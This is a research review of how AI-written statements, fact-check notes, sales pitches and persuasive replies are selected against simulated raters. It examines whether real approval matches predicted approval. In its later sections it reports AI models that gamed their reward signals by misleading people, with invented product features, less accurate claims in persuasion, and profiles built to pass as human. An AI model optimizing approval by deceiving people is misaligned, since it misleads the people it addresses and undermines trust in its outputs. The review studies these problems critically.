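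One statement can't express the views of a large and divided population, so Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a process that produces several. The current version of their paper reports surveys on abortion policy from August 2024. GPT-4o used each of 100 Americans' survey answers to predict how well a statement would capture that person's view, on a scale from 0 to 6. The process chose five statements, one per round. In the first round, it searched for the statement whose twentieth-highest predicted rating was highest, assigned it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, and removed those people. It then repeated the search among the remaining people.

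The goal is a property called *balanced justified representation*. A slate of five statements for 100 people fails if there is a group of at least 20 who all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statements below that level. Such a group is large enough to deserve its own statement, and there is one its members could agree on.

Each round of this process was a form of best-of-N selection. The system wrote new candidates for several clusters of like-minded people and reconsidered unused candidates from earlier rounds. If every call to the language model succeeded, the system chose among 9 candidates in the first round and 31 in the last.

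*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the approach to statements of different lengths. Its system, PROSE, divides a word limit among people. With 80 people and 160 words, a group of 20 can claim a statement of up to 40 words. At each step, PROSE prefers the candidate statement with the most predicted supporters at a given level.

### How much people gained from selection

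Bakker and colleagues compared best-of-16 statements with single statements from the same fine-tuned model to isolate the effect of selection. An overoptimization study needs this comparison between winners and random candidates. Participants also rated statements from two versions of Chinchilla that had instructions but no fine-tuning.

People agreed more with the selected statements. The regression coefficient, in log-odds, was 0.12 (standard error 0.047) in an evaluation with 530 participants and 0.26 (standard error 0.071) in another with 267 participants, on topics absent from the training data. If someone has a 50% chance of giving an unselected statement at least a certain rating, the chance for a selected one is 53% in the first evaluation and 56% in the second. Fine-tuning seems to have helped more than selection, with coefficients of 0.40 and 0.35 for the fine-tuned model over the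 better-prompted one.

Multiplying the standard errors by 2.80 gives the smallest gains the two evaluations would usually detect, about 3 and 5 percentage points near 50%. They could also have detected an overoptimization gap of about that size, because the reward model's predictions have no sampling noise. But Bakker and colleagues did not report the predicted gain, so a real gain of 3 points could have accompanied a predicted gain of 4 points or 15.

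The missing figure would be easy to calculate from the reward model's scores. The model learned to predict which of two statements a person prefers, so the difference between two scores converts into a probability. Averaging these probabilities over pairs of selected and unselected statements that participants rated would give a predicted win rate for the selected ones, and the participants' ratings give the real win rate.

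Bakker and colleagues tested the reward model's accuracy on data from these evaluations. It predicted people's preferences better than six simple rules, such as choosing the longer statement. But the test pooled statements from all four versions of the system. A reward model can do well on this mixture by recognizing the weaker versions' statements, even if it is much worse at choosing among 16 drafts from the best version. Reporting accuracy separately for the selected statements would have been more informative. The experiment also compared only two levels of selection, 1 and 16 candidates, so it can't show whether a longer search would have caused a reversal.

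The researchers' exclusion rule may also have affected the results. Everyone rated each statement twice, and the researchers kept the 69% of evaluation participants whose two sets of ratings passed a threshold of 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa can be low for people who hardly vary their ratings. Someone who gave every statement a 6, then changed one rating to 5 the second time, would have a kappa of 0 and be excluded. The filter may therefore have removed some people who approved of nearly everything, along with inattentive participants.

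Tessler and colleagues recruited 1,692 people in 349 groups for experiments on the Habermas Machine, including a test of what its reward model contributes. Comparing the system with a version that lacks the reward model would give another measure of the real gain from selection. The main text gives no figure for this comparison and leaves the detailed results to the supplement. Estimating the overoptimization gap would require the reward model's predicted rankings for the statements in both conditions, matched with participants' rankings. Those data could show whether selected statements beat unselected ones as often as predicted, but they couldn't provide the gap before selection because rankings are relative.

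The participants' vote gives the Habermas Machine some protection that a fully simulated system lacks. If the reward model overrates one of the statements shown, the group can choose another. But the vote doesn't help if all the statements shown share the same fault.

### Does the welfare function matter?

In a further experiment, Bakker and colleagues varied the welfare function, selecting statements by the average, the product or the lowest of the predicted scores. They then calculated all three kinds of welfare for every statement from people's real ratings. If the selection had worked as intended, the statements chosen to maximize the lowest predicted score would have done best on the lowest real rating, and similarly for the other two.

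None of the three ways of choosing statements did best on its own measure. The confidence interval excluded chance in only one comparison, and that result was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Statements chosen for the highest average rating had a higher minimum rating than statements chosen to raise the minimum.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three functions tend to favor similar statements because a statement with a high average usually suits the dissenters fairly well too. Prediction error is another possible explanation. Averaging over five members cancels some of the errors, whereas the lowest prediction is often the lowest because of its error. If five people like a statement equally, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average prediction has a standard deviation of 0.45 points and the lowest has a standard deviation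 of 0.67. Selecting on the lowest prediction would therefore favor lucky errors more often than selecting on the average.

The distinction matters to a developer who wants to protect minorities. If the functions favor similar statements, the choice between them is harmless. But if the lowest prediction is mostly noise, the developer could claim that a system serves the group's most reluctant member when it hardly takes that member's views into account. Comparing each member's predicted score with their real rating would help separate the two explanations.

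### Who judged the statements

In both DeepMind studies, most of the judges were people whose opinions the system had read. Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for each session, so the people in the evaluations had not supplied training data for the reward model. But approval from group members doesn't show how people outside the group would respond.

For some statements, Bakker and colleagues gave the system the opinions of only three or four members of a five-person group, without telling the group. Members whose opinions were left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated the quality of the writing about the same. This is some evidence that the system fitted its statements to the particular people whose opinions it received, and did not just write things that most people like.

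A good simulator might have predicted the drop in agreement, so the drop alone is not an overoptimization gap. The reward model can predict a person's agreement from their written opinion alone, and the excluded members had written theirs. Its predictions for them would show whether it overestimated agreement more for people whose opinions were not used in the selection.

#### The comparison with human mediators

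In the best-known test of the Habermas Machine, people preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. This comparison involved 439 people in 75 groups. The often-cited figure of 5,734 participants is the total across all the study's experiments. One member of each group was trained to mediate and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine.

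After adjusting for repeated answers, Tessler and colleagues estimate the preference at 57.5% (confidence interval 53.5% to 61.4%). An interval that wide implies that the experiment could usually detect a preference of about 56% or more. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words, compared with 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length.

This is good evidence that the whole system can compete with trained but non-professional mediators. It doesn't isolate the contribution of selection, because the mediators and the machine also differ in other ways. The reward model could have predicted how group members would rank the mediator's statement against the machine's. Comparing that prediction with the 56% would test the simulator on a selected statement, but the article's results don't include this comparison.

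Another 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions rated the two kinds of statement. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no detectable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, yet the article's opening summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. These ratings measure the quality of a summary, not whether the raters would endorse it.

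Tessler and colleagues also tested the machine with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Endorsement was about as high as among participants recruited online. The results are therefore less likely to depend on an unusual sample, but the new participants again judged statements written from their own group's opinions.

#### When the discussion changes people's minds

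Taking part in a discussion can change what people think, which complicates measuring the gap for a mediator. In the three main cohorts of the *Science* study, agreement within discussion groups on the underlying issue rose by about 8 percentage points on average. It didn't rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. People said their view had moved closer to the group's in about 30% of discussions.

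The reward model predicts agreement from opinions that people wrote before the discussion. Suppose it predicts that 70% of members will agree with a statement when only 64% would have agreed before the discussion. If the discussion then persuades another 6% of members, the final measurement will show no gap. The model still overestimated agreement before the discussion, so it could mislead a developer who used it to choose statements for people who skip the discussion.

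A study could limit this problem by asking people to judge the initial statements before anyone writes a critique and again at the end. It could also ask them to judge the winning statement and a random candidate at both times. If the discussion made people more favorable to both by the same amount, the change would cancel out of the overoptimization gap.

Critiques improved the statements. In an experiment with 245 people, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred revised statements from a machine that had read the critiques to statements from one that had not (coefficient 0.34, standard error 0.12). This comparison measures the value of more human input. It doesn't show whether the reward model's scores were inflated.

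#### A fresh sample for the slate of five

Fish and colleagues went further in separating contributors from judges. They built a slate of five statements from the answers of 100 Americans, then asked a new sample of 100 to rate those statements and five from a baseline slate, which GPT-4o had written directly after reading all the original answers.

The researchers then matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. After matching, 84 of the 100 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels, compared with 78 for the baseline. The average rating was 5.31 on the scale from 0 to 6, compared with 5.15 for the baseline.

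These results are encouraging for people who had no influence on the slate. But the researchers matched people to statements using the same ratings they then reported, which slightly inflates the human ratings through a winner's curse. If a person liked all five statements equally and their ratings varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the five would exceed their typical rating by about 1.2 points on average. The true inflation is probably smaller, because many ratings were already at the top of the scale and the matching could not give everyone their favorite. Asking people to rate the statements again after the matching would remove this inflation.

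The baseline benefited from the same matching, so the difference between the slates is less affected. That difference is 6 points in the share of people in the top two levels. With 100 people rating both slates, the study could usually detect a difference of about 11 points if each person's two results had a correlation of 0.5, or 16 points if the two were unrelated. The study was therefore too small to establish which slate was better, and it covered only one slate on one subject.

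Fish and colleagues also used the ratings to check representation. For each slate, they looked for groups whose members would all have been happier, in the sense defined earlier, with a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had 5 people for their own slate and 9 for the baseline, and a violation requires 20. This supports the claim that their slate was proportional, but the search covered only a handful of alternatives, so it could have missed a violation involving a statement that nobody in the second survey saw.

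The main text reports neither the predicted ratings for the final slate nor a set of unselected candidates from the same generator. Both would be easy to add. If the second sample answered the same opening questions as the first, GPT-4o could predict each person's rating of every statement in advance. Including five random candidates in the survey would then let researchers measure the gap between predicted and actual ratings before and after selection.

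### Results that rest on the model's own predictions

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions before using them. The original 100 participants had each rated five example statements, and the model predicted each rating from the person's written answers and their other four ratings. Its average error was 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. Accuracy was similar for pairs with the same person or the same statement, so the model was not simply identifying popular statements or generous raters.

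Ratings are easier to predict in this test than during selection. GPT-4o wrote the five example statements in advance to express distinct positions on abortion. A person who wants abortion banned and one who wants it always legal will rate such statements very differently, and their written answers make it easy to predict who will rate each one higher. Many of the optimizer's candidates, by contrast, express similar positions in different words. Five statements are also too few to estimate the simulator's average error on new ones.

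The original participants never saw the statements that the system wrote from their answers, so Fish and colleagues had to evaluate those statements using the model's predictions. They drew random groups of four participants and compared a generated statement with the four that the participants had written. Each statement's score was the lowest rating the model predicted for anyone in the group. A single generated statement beat all four human ones 61.1% of the time, and the best of four generated statements did so 79.0% of the time.

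The rise from 61.1% to 79.0% is a simulated gain from selection. The same predictor chose the best of the four generated statements and then judged it, so some rise was inevitable. If the predicted scores were pure noise, one generated statement would beat four human ones 20% of the time, because any of the five would be equally likely to rank first. The best of four generated statements would win 50% of the time, because four of the eight would be generated. Selection would appear to add 30 points without improving anything. Only human ratings could show how much of the observed 18-point rise is real.

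Fish and colleagues compare another of their simulated results, a win rate of 87.2%, with a figure of 78% from Bakker and colleagues. They note that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 78% comes from real ratings, in which people disagreed with the machine in ways a predictor might have missed.

#### Replacing the judge with a second prompt

Boehmer and colleagues took their data from online reviews of two kinds of medication and from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and they could not go back to the people who had written the comments. They point out that testing PROSE with its own predictions would have given the system an unfair advantage, so they used a second method, in which GPT-4o reasons step by step before it gives a rating from 1 to 6.

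By this measure, PROSE had the highest average rating on all four datasets, between 3.39 and 3.87, and 14 of its 16 leads over the four automatic baselines were statistically significant. The researchers also gave two of the baselines an advantage by using the second set of ratings to match people with statements. PROSE therefore did not rank first just because it was judged by the score it had optimized.

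The second method used the same language model with a different prompt, so the two sets of predictions may share errors. Boehmer and colleagues report that their correlation was relatively low. This could mean that the methods make different mistakes, which would make the test more independent, or that at least one of them measures people's opinions poorly. Only human ratings could show which explanation is right.

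The second set of ratings also showed that the slates didn't serve some people well. Boehmer and colleagues took 100 of the candidates PROSE had generated for each dataset and checked how many would justify a complaint from a group entitled to a statement of that length. Between 5% and 19% did, depending on the dataset. The baselines generally did worse, at 13% to 68%.

While building PROSE, the researchers found a bias of the kind that an optimizer can exploit. Language models tended to give short, generic statements high ratings. A system that simply maximized predicted agreement would therefore drift toward saying very little. To counter this, PROSE asks GPT-4o for an agreement score and a specificity score, both from 1 to 6, and calculates

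$$\text{utility} = \text{agreement} - c \times \frac{6 - \text{specificity}}{5}$$

where specificity measures how many details of a person's opinion appear in the statement, and $c$ was 1 in the experiments. A statement that leaves out all of a person's details loses one point. The correction makes vague statements less attractive, but the size of the penalty was the researchers' choice. Real people might object more or less strongly to vagueness, and a study could estimate the right penalty by asking them to rate short and long versions of the same position.

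The people who wrote the drug reviews also gave star ratings, which were not part of PROSE's input. Boehmer and colleagues found that people assigned to the same statement had usually given similar ratings, although those with middling ratings were sometimes grouped with people who had given extreme ones. PROSE had therefore grouped people sensibly, but this check does not show whether they would endorse the statement written for them.

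### How prediction errors leave groups unrepresented

Boehmer and colleagues had no human ratings, but for one version of their process they proved a limit on how much errors in predicted ratings can harm the finished slate. Suppose no predicted rating is off by more than $\beta$ points, and the generator falls short of the best available statement by at most $\delta$ points. Then the members of any sufficiently large group can't all be more than $2\beta + \delta$ points worse off than they would be with a statement they could have agreed on.

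The factor of 2 comes from errors in opposite directions. The predictor may rate a good statement $\beta$ points too low and a worse one $\beta$ points too high, so the process assigns the worse one to the group. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no process relying on predictions of this quality can have a better guarantee.

This guarantee depends on a limit, $\beta$, on the error for every possible statement, so that even a longer search can't find a statement overrated by more than $\beta$. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can guarantee such a limit for a language model. The average error of 0.93 points in Fish and colleagues' test implies only that the largest error was at least 0.93. Even if the largest error were exactly 0.93, the guarantee would allow a group to lose nearly 1.9 points on a scale with a range of 6.

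To test less extreme cases, Boehmer and colleagues simulated populations in which they knew everyone's true preferences. Each population had 60 people with random opinions on five issues. The researchers added random errors of up to $\beta$ points to the predicted ratings and made the generator less accurate at the same time. The results below are for the more thorough version of their process.

| Largest rating error | Average utility | Average utility at the tenth percentile | Populations out of 100 with a violation |
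|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.49 | 1.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.98 | 45 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.53 | 100 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 0.22 | 100 |

With errors of up to 1 point, the average barely changed, but nearly half the populations had a group that deserved a better statement. A study of a real slate could easily miss this if it reported only average endorsement. When the researchers made the errors as harmful as possible within the same limits, the number of populations with a violation at the 1-point level rose to 68. Several kinds of error increased together, so the table doesn't show how much of the harm came from the predicted ratings alone.

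Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard that doesn't depend on the predictor. After the process produces a slate, participants would vote on it alongside statements that other participants had written. The slate would take effect only if no human-written statement revealed a group with a justified complaint. This check uses real votes where an error would do the most damage, but it could still miss a better statement that nobody thought to write.

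### Agents that deliberate for absent users

The systems so far ask people to write their own opinions. Delegated deliberation removes that step too, by having an AI agent take part on a person's behalf. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues cite 2023 work by Jarrett, Pislar and colleagues on using language models to represent individual judgments in group decisions. Low and colleagues' HABERMOLT platform is a more recent example.

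The Habermas Machine can err in predicting how a user would rank each statement. Delegation adds an earlier source of error, because the agent must first work out what its user thinks about the topic. If it gets that opinion wrong, a ranking that fits the opinion will also be wrong. The opinions that HABERMOLT's agents wrote from stored memory were similar to one another, which may be a sign of this error. Agents that lean toward the same view will agree more easily than their users would. They may also favor statements that express the shared leaning, so selection could make the error worse.

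The similarity measurement doesn't show how large that effect is, since it compares opinions with each other and not with users' verdicts on the winning statements. A direct test would be to have a random sample of users rank the same statements their agents had ranked, including some the agents had ranked low. To locate the error, the researchers could have half of these users correct their agent's opinion first. If the corrected agents predicted their users' rankings much better, most of the error would come from the stored profile. If they did no better, the error would come from how the simulator predicts people's responses to statements, even when their opinions are known.

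Users who answer such a survey may be more engaged than those who never return to the platform. Their agents probably have more information to work from, so the test could make delegation look more accurate than it is for everyone else. Inviting users at random and reporting the response rate would at least show how serious this problem might be.

### The systems compared

The last column gives the smallest difference in real endorsement that each experiment would usually have detected, calculated from the published standard errors or sample sizes. The two older systems used models based on Chinchilla. Tessler and colleagues found that their fine-tuned version outperformed a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, but the gaps could be larger or smaller with current language models.

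| System | Score it optimized | Who judged the result | What it was compared with | Predicted and real endorsement of selected statements | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues, consensus model | Average predicted agreement, best of 16 | 797 group members in two evaluations | Unselected statements from the same model, two prompted models and, in separate sessions, human opinions | Not compared | Real gain of about 3 points on familiar topics and 5 on new ones |
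| Tessler and colleagues, Habermas Machine | Winner of an election with predicted rankings | Group members, plus 155 outsiders who rated quality | Human mediators, and versions that tested the reward model's contribution | Not compared in the main article | Preference of about 56% over mediators |
| Fish and colleagues, slate of five | Twentieth-highest predicted rating in the first round, from 9 to 31 candidates per round | 100 new participants | A slate that GPT-4o wrote directly | Not compared in the main text | 11 to 16 points between slates |
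| Boehmer and colleagues, PROSE | Number of people predicted to support a statement at a given level | GPT-4o with a different prompt | Four automatic baselines | No human ratings | None for real endorsement |

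## Checks run on systems optimized against simulated raters and audiences

Other systems optimize text for people who had no part in producing it, such as online shoppers, readers of a personal profile or volunteers who rate fact-checking notes. Evaluations of these systems come closer to measuring the overoptimization gap. Three research groups compared selected texts with unselected ones from the same generator, and a fourth published both a simulated and a human win rate. None of the four showed how the gap changes as selection pressure rises. Some of the results also suggest that people may endorse a text because it misleads them, a problem that measuring the gap cannot reveal.

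### Supernotes and the simulated jury

De and colleagues tested their pipeline for Community Notes on 100 posts from X. For each post, participants saw the pipeline's winning note, called a Supernote, and the best note that users had written, in random order and without labels. The 42 participants, split evenly between left-leaning and right-leaning Americans, judged 12 posts each. They chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 71% to 79%).

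This is good evidence for the whole pipeline but weak evidence for the simulated jury that picked each winner from up to 100 drafts. The rival notes had not yet won enough support to appear on X, and a language model can beat stronger notes without a jury. *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists the information missing from a post and its existing notes, runs one targeted web search and writes a single note. Evaluators preferred its notes in 69% of comparisons with human-written notes that had already reached helpful status. The two studies used different posts and judges, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

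De and colleagues better isolated the jury's contribution in a smaller follow-up, in which 20 new participants compared Supernotes with randomly chosen drafts from the same generator on 40 posts. Participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time (57% to 66%). For pairs that drew on the same existing notes, and so differed mainly in wording, the figure was 59.1%, with an interval starting at 50%.

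The random drafts apparently did not have to pass the pipeline's checks on links, neutrality and speculation, so part of Supernotes' advantage may come from filtering. The most common fault was invalid links, which affected 8% of drafts. If a tenth of the random drafts were faulty and lost every comparison, Supernotes would have beaten the rest about 57% of the time. The simulated jury had scored every draft, so De and colleagues could have calculated a predicted win rate for the same pairs, but they do not report one.

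#### A shortfall with several possible causes

The main test allows an incomplete comparison of predicted and real endorsement. X's algorithm gives each note a helpfulness score and displays notes that score above 0.4. De and colleagues included a post only if the simulated jury scored its Supernote above 0.4 and above the best existing note. When they ran the algorithm on the participants' ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24. All 100 Supernotes were therefore predicted to qualify for display, but their average score from real ratings was at least 0.08 below the predicted average, on a scale where unanimous "helpful" votes give about 0.6.

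Ordinary inaccuracy doesn't explain this. The simulated scores of existing notes were off by 0.09 on average, but errors in both directions would mostly cancel over 100 notes.

Selection probably explains some of the shortfall. De and colleagues chose the generator's instructions partly because they produced the highest average simulated score, and then kept the highest-scoring draft for each post. The 0.4 rule was another source of winner's curse, because a post was more likely to enter the study if the jury had overrated its note.

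However, the simulated jurors were a random sample of the volunteers who rate notes on X, while the participants were paid members of an online panel. If those participants rated every note less generously, the scores would have fallen short even without selection.

The real and simulated scores may also have been calculated differently. Only about five participants judged each post, and *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of notes written by a language model, points out that X's algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings, whereas the simulated scores came from an ordinary least-squares fit. If the penalty applied to the participants' ratings, it lowered the real scores for a reason unrelated to approval.

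De and colleagues may already have the data to separate these causes. Every participant rated ten divisive notes, which let the algorithm estimate that person's viewpoint and general leniency. The simulator represents raters on X by the same two numbers, so it could predict each participant's rating of each Supernote. Comparing those predictions with the actual ratings would remove the change of panel and the difference in scoring as possible causes. Repeating the comparison for random drafts would give the pre-selection gap.

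#### Sampling the jurors' votes

An early version of the jury inflated its scores by recording only each juror's most likely answer. The simulator gives each juror a probability of answering "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". If every juror had a 60% chance of finding a note helpful, the note would get a unanimous vote and the maximum score of about 0.6. Many drafts could then tie at the top, leaving the optimizer no good basis for choosing between them.

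De and colleagues fixed this by drawing each vote at random from the predicted probabilities, so that about 60% of the jurors in the example vote "helpful". On existing notes, this cut the average error from 0.16 to 0.09. It works only if the probabilities are calibrated, and De and colleagues found that they nearly were on human-written notes.

Random votes add sampling noise that the optimizer can exploit, and drawing a new jury for each draft adds more. With a fixed jury, the least-squares score is a weighted sum of the votes, so replacing each random vote with its expected value gives the expected score without the voting noise. Using the same jury for all 100 drafts would remove score differences caused by drawing different juries.

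### AI-written notes that real raters judge

X has let outside AI systems propose notes since September 2025, and volunteers rate those notes the same way they rate human-written ones. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these systems, the Community Writer, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They froze its code and models for 28 days in June 2026 to measure it. During that period it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status.

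The Community Writer selects drafts in two stages. First, two language models each write up to three drafts, and a classifier trained on past ratings picks the best from each model. Other models then reject drafts they expect to fail. Choosing among three drafts is mild selection, but the rejection stage is severe. The system submitted notes for 12% to 30% of the posts for which it had a draft, depending on how strongly users had signalled that the posts needed a note. Of the posts with a submitted note, 7.9% to 10.5% ended up with a helpful one.

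These figures come from real raters judging new notes, but they do not measure an overoptimization gap. Miller and colleagues do not report the success rate that the selecting models predicted for the submitted notes. They also submitted no unselected drafts for comparison, so the effect of selection is unknown.

Helpful status is also an imperfect measure of endorsement. A note effectively needs ten ratings to reach it, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. The Community Writer also deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. A note can therefore miss helpful status because too few people saw it. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 18% of human notes reached helpful status, compared with 13% of the language model's notes. But the model's notes appeared later and collected fewer ratings, and about 85% of individual human writers had a success rate below 13%.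 The share of raters who find a note helpful would be a better measure of the gap than the note's final status.

The Community Writer could run the missing comparison during normal operation. It already submits a second model's note on a random 10% of posts. On a similar random sample, it could record the predicted approval of its selected draft and of a randomly chosen draft, then submit the random one. The raters would come from the same community that the classifier was trained to predict, which would avoid the change of panel in the Supernotes study. Raters can see that an AI wrote the note, so the classifier would need that information too. The sample should be small because the test would use volunteers' time on drafts predicted to fail.

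*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes that language models write notes and human raters alone decide which ones appear. Like the participants' vote in the Habermas Machine, this human approval limits the damage from a note that the simulator overrates. The protection fails if the human raters make the same mistake as the simulator, for example by accepting a false claim that sounds well sourced.

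### Selected and unselected texts from the same model

An earlier study, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), included nearly all the arms needed to measure the gap. The researchers asked people whether a human or an AI had written personal profiles for dating, freelance work or home rentals. They trained classifiers to predict the answers, generated new profiles and kept the 20% that the classifiers rated most likely to seem human. They then tested random samples of these on 200 new participants for each type of profile.

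People judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.6% of unselected AI profiles and 51.7% of profiles written by people. Selection raised the rate by 14 points among people who had not trained the classifiers. With roughly 1,200 judgments in each arm, the study could usually detect a difference of about 6 points.

The classifiers predicted individual answers on held-out profiles with only about 58% accuracy, but people disagreed so much about the same profile that accuracy could not go much higher. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. At that level, even a simulator given the exact share of people who would call each profile human would predict only about 61% of individual answers correctly. Low accuracy can therefore reflect disagreement among people more than a fault in the simulator.

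The main article gives no predicted rate for the selected profiles, but the published accuracy allows a rough estimate. If the classifiers were calibrated and their predictions were normally distributed around 50%, an accuracy of 58% implies that predicted rates varied between profiles with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The top fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the predicted gain would have been about 14 points, almost exactly the real gain.

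This suggests that the overoptimization gap was small, but it's only an estimate. The accuracy figure covers human-written and AI-written profiles together, and Jakesch and colleagues used a different classifier for each type. Publishing the average prediction for the selected and unselected profiles would settle the question. Keeping the top fifth is also mild selection, comparable to choosing the best of about eight.

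#### Choosing replies in a conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested selection on a much larger scale. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations predicted how much each reply would change the person's mind on a political issue, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. British participants reported how much they agreed with a statement about the issue before and after the conversation. The two experiments that tested this method had about 47,000 participants, although many were in other conditions.

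For two open models, choosing replies this way increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points over the same models without selection. For models that companies had already refined, the change was −0.08 points in one experiment and 0.80 in the other. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the refined models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. This fits the earlier result that the real gain from selection depends on how much candidates differ in real endorsement.

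Selection pressure accumulated over the conversation, so it was heavier than a choice among 12 suggests. Best-of-12 has a divergence of about 1.6 nats per reply. If the model wrote one reply in each of the seven turns of an average conversation, the total was about 11 nats, slightly more than in Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-N run. The open models still became more persuasive overall. The experiments didn't test intermediate levels of selection, so they can't show whether a lighter search would have worked better.

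The main results also omit how much persuasion the reward model predicted for the chosen replies. The real gain of 2.32 points could have fallen far short of the prediction or exceeded it. The reward model scored every reply, so researchers could compare its predictions with the measured changes in opinion, after allowing for the difference between a prediction at one turn and the effect of a whole conversation.

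### A simulated win rate that people matched

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou of Stanford University trained small language models to please simulated customers, voters and social media users. For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for a product. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers, some with profiles of film characters, who each explained their views and chose a pitch. El and Zou then trained the model toward the pitch the majority chose. In the version they tested on people, the model also learned to predict the simulated customers' comments.

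On products not used in training, the simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's 55.9% of the time. Real people preferred them in 56.2% of 925 choices. Measured by win rates, the overoptimization gap is therefore −0.3 points, or no visible gap.

El and Zou assumed that all 925 choices were independent, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 53.0% to 59.4% for the human win rate. But the choices came from 38 people and covered only 49 products, with 19 people judging each one. If the true preference for the trained model varies between products with a standard deviation of 15 points and between people with a standard deviation of 10, the interval widens to about 50% to 62%, and the 925 choices provide only as much information as about 260 independent ones.

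Under those assumptions, the study had little power to find a gap. If training had achieved nothing with real people, the trained model's win rate with them would have been 50% and the gap about 6 points, which a study of this size would have detected only about half the time. The simulated win rate also comes from 1,024 products, whereas people judged only 49. Reporting the simulated win rate for those 49 pairs would make the comparison more precise, because some products favor the trained model with both audiences.

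El and Zou answer doubts about simulation with this result, which they call strong evidence that training on simulated customers transfers to real ones. They have a point. If the model had only learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's peculiarities, real people would have had no reason to prefer its pitches, and the best estimate is that they did prefer them. The result also agrees with the profile study, where selection against a simple classifier greatly changed new people's judgments.

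The evidence is limited to mild optimization of one model on one task. Training made a single pass over preferred pitches, each chosen from only two. El and Zou ran twelve combinations of model, task and training method with this audience, and the combination they tested on people had the third-largest simulated gain. They did not test campaign speeches or social media posts on people. Heavier training could still produce a gap, as it did for the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment.

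El and Zou also argue that human approval may matter less if AI assistants start shopping on people's behalf. Simulated customers would then resemble the real audience, so the simulation would predict sales better, but the person who pays for the product could still be disappointed.

### Endorsement obtained by misleading content

A simulated win rate can match the human one because both audiences believe the same false claim. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Someone who sees only the two pitches has no reason to doubt this. If the simulated customers and the real people both like silicone, approval rises equally in both groups and the overoptimization gap stays at zero.

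In the condition that people tested, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, a relative increase of 14% but only about 3 more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou had GPT-4o check all the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and original models had identical rates. This condition alone is therefore weak evidence that training made the pitches less honest.

The wider experiment gives more support. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 29% on average across the models and training methods, and by 18% when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated customers defined by demographics. In campaign speeches, populist language rose with both audiences. Invented figures rose by 25% with the original audience but did not change on average with the demographic one, so some of the harms depend on how the simulation represents people.

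False claims can explain only a little of the human preference for the trained model. Even if the misleading pitches, 2.6% of the total, had won all their comparisons instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 points to the win rate, and the measured gain was 6.2 points. The checks may have missed subtler exaggeration. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 sales pitches, but a sample of 20 is too small to establish how many misleading pitches GPT-4o missed.

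Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar drawback with far more data. When the reward model chose the open models' replies, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points, and each conversation contained about 1.15 more claims on average. People found conversations with more factual claims more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

The researchers tested whether falsehood itself was persuasive by telling one model to use fabricated information. The model made more inaccurate claims than when told to use facts and evidence, but it was no more persuasive (it scored 0.73 points lower, a difference within chance). This suggests that the loss of accuracy was mostly a byproduct of making more claims. If so, a developer could filter out the false claims without losing much persuasiveness. The same may not be true of a policy proposal, where a false claim about costs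 might be the main reason people support it.

The profile study is an extreme case because an AI had written every selected profile, so participants were wrong whenever they judged one to be human. Selection succeeded by increasing the number of these mistakes, and the apparent agreement between prediction and reality shows only that the classifiers predicted them well.

#### Informed judges and accuracy tests

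A study can test whether approval of an optimized text depends on people not knowing the facts. One random group judges the texts as usual, and another first reads a neutral summary of the facts, such as a product's specifications or a policy's costs. Suppose the simulator predicts a 56% win rate for the optimized text, and the actual rate is 56% in the first group but 51% in the informed group. The simulator predicted uninformed approval correctly, but five of the six points gained over an even 50% depend on people not knowing the facts.

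Both groups must judge texts from every arm, and the summary must cover the same topics for all of them. Otherwise the summary could lower support for one text just by drawing attention to its subject. Using separate groups also requires the larger samples calculated earlier. Someone has to decide which facts belong in the summary, which may be difficult when the facts are in dispute.

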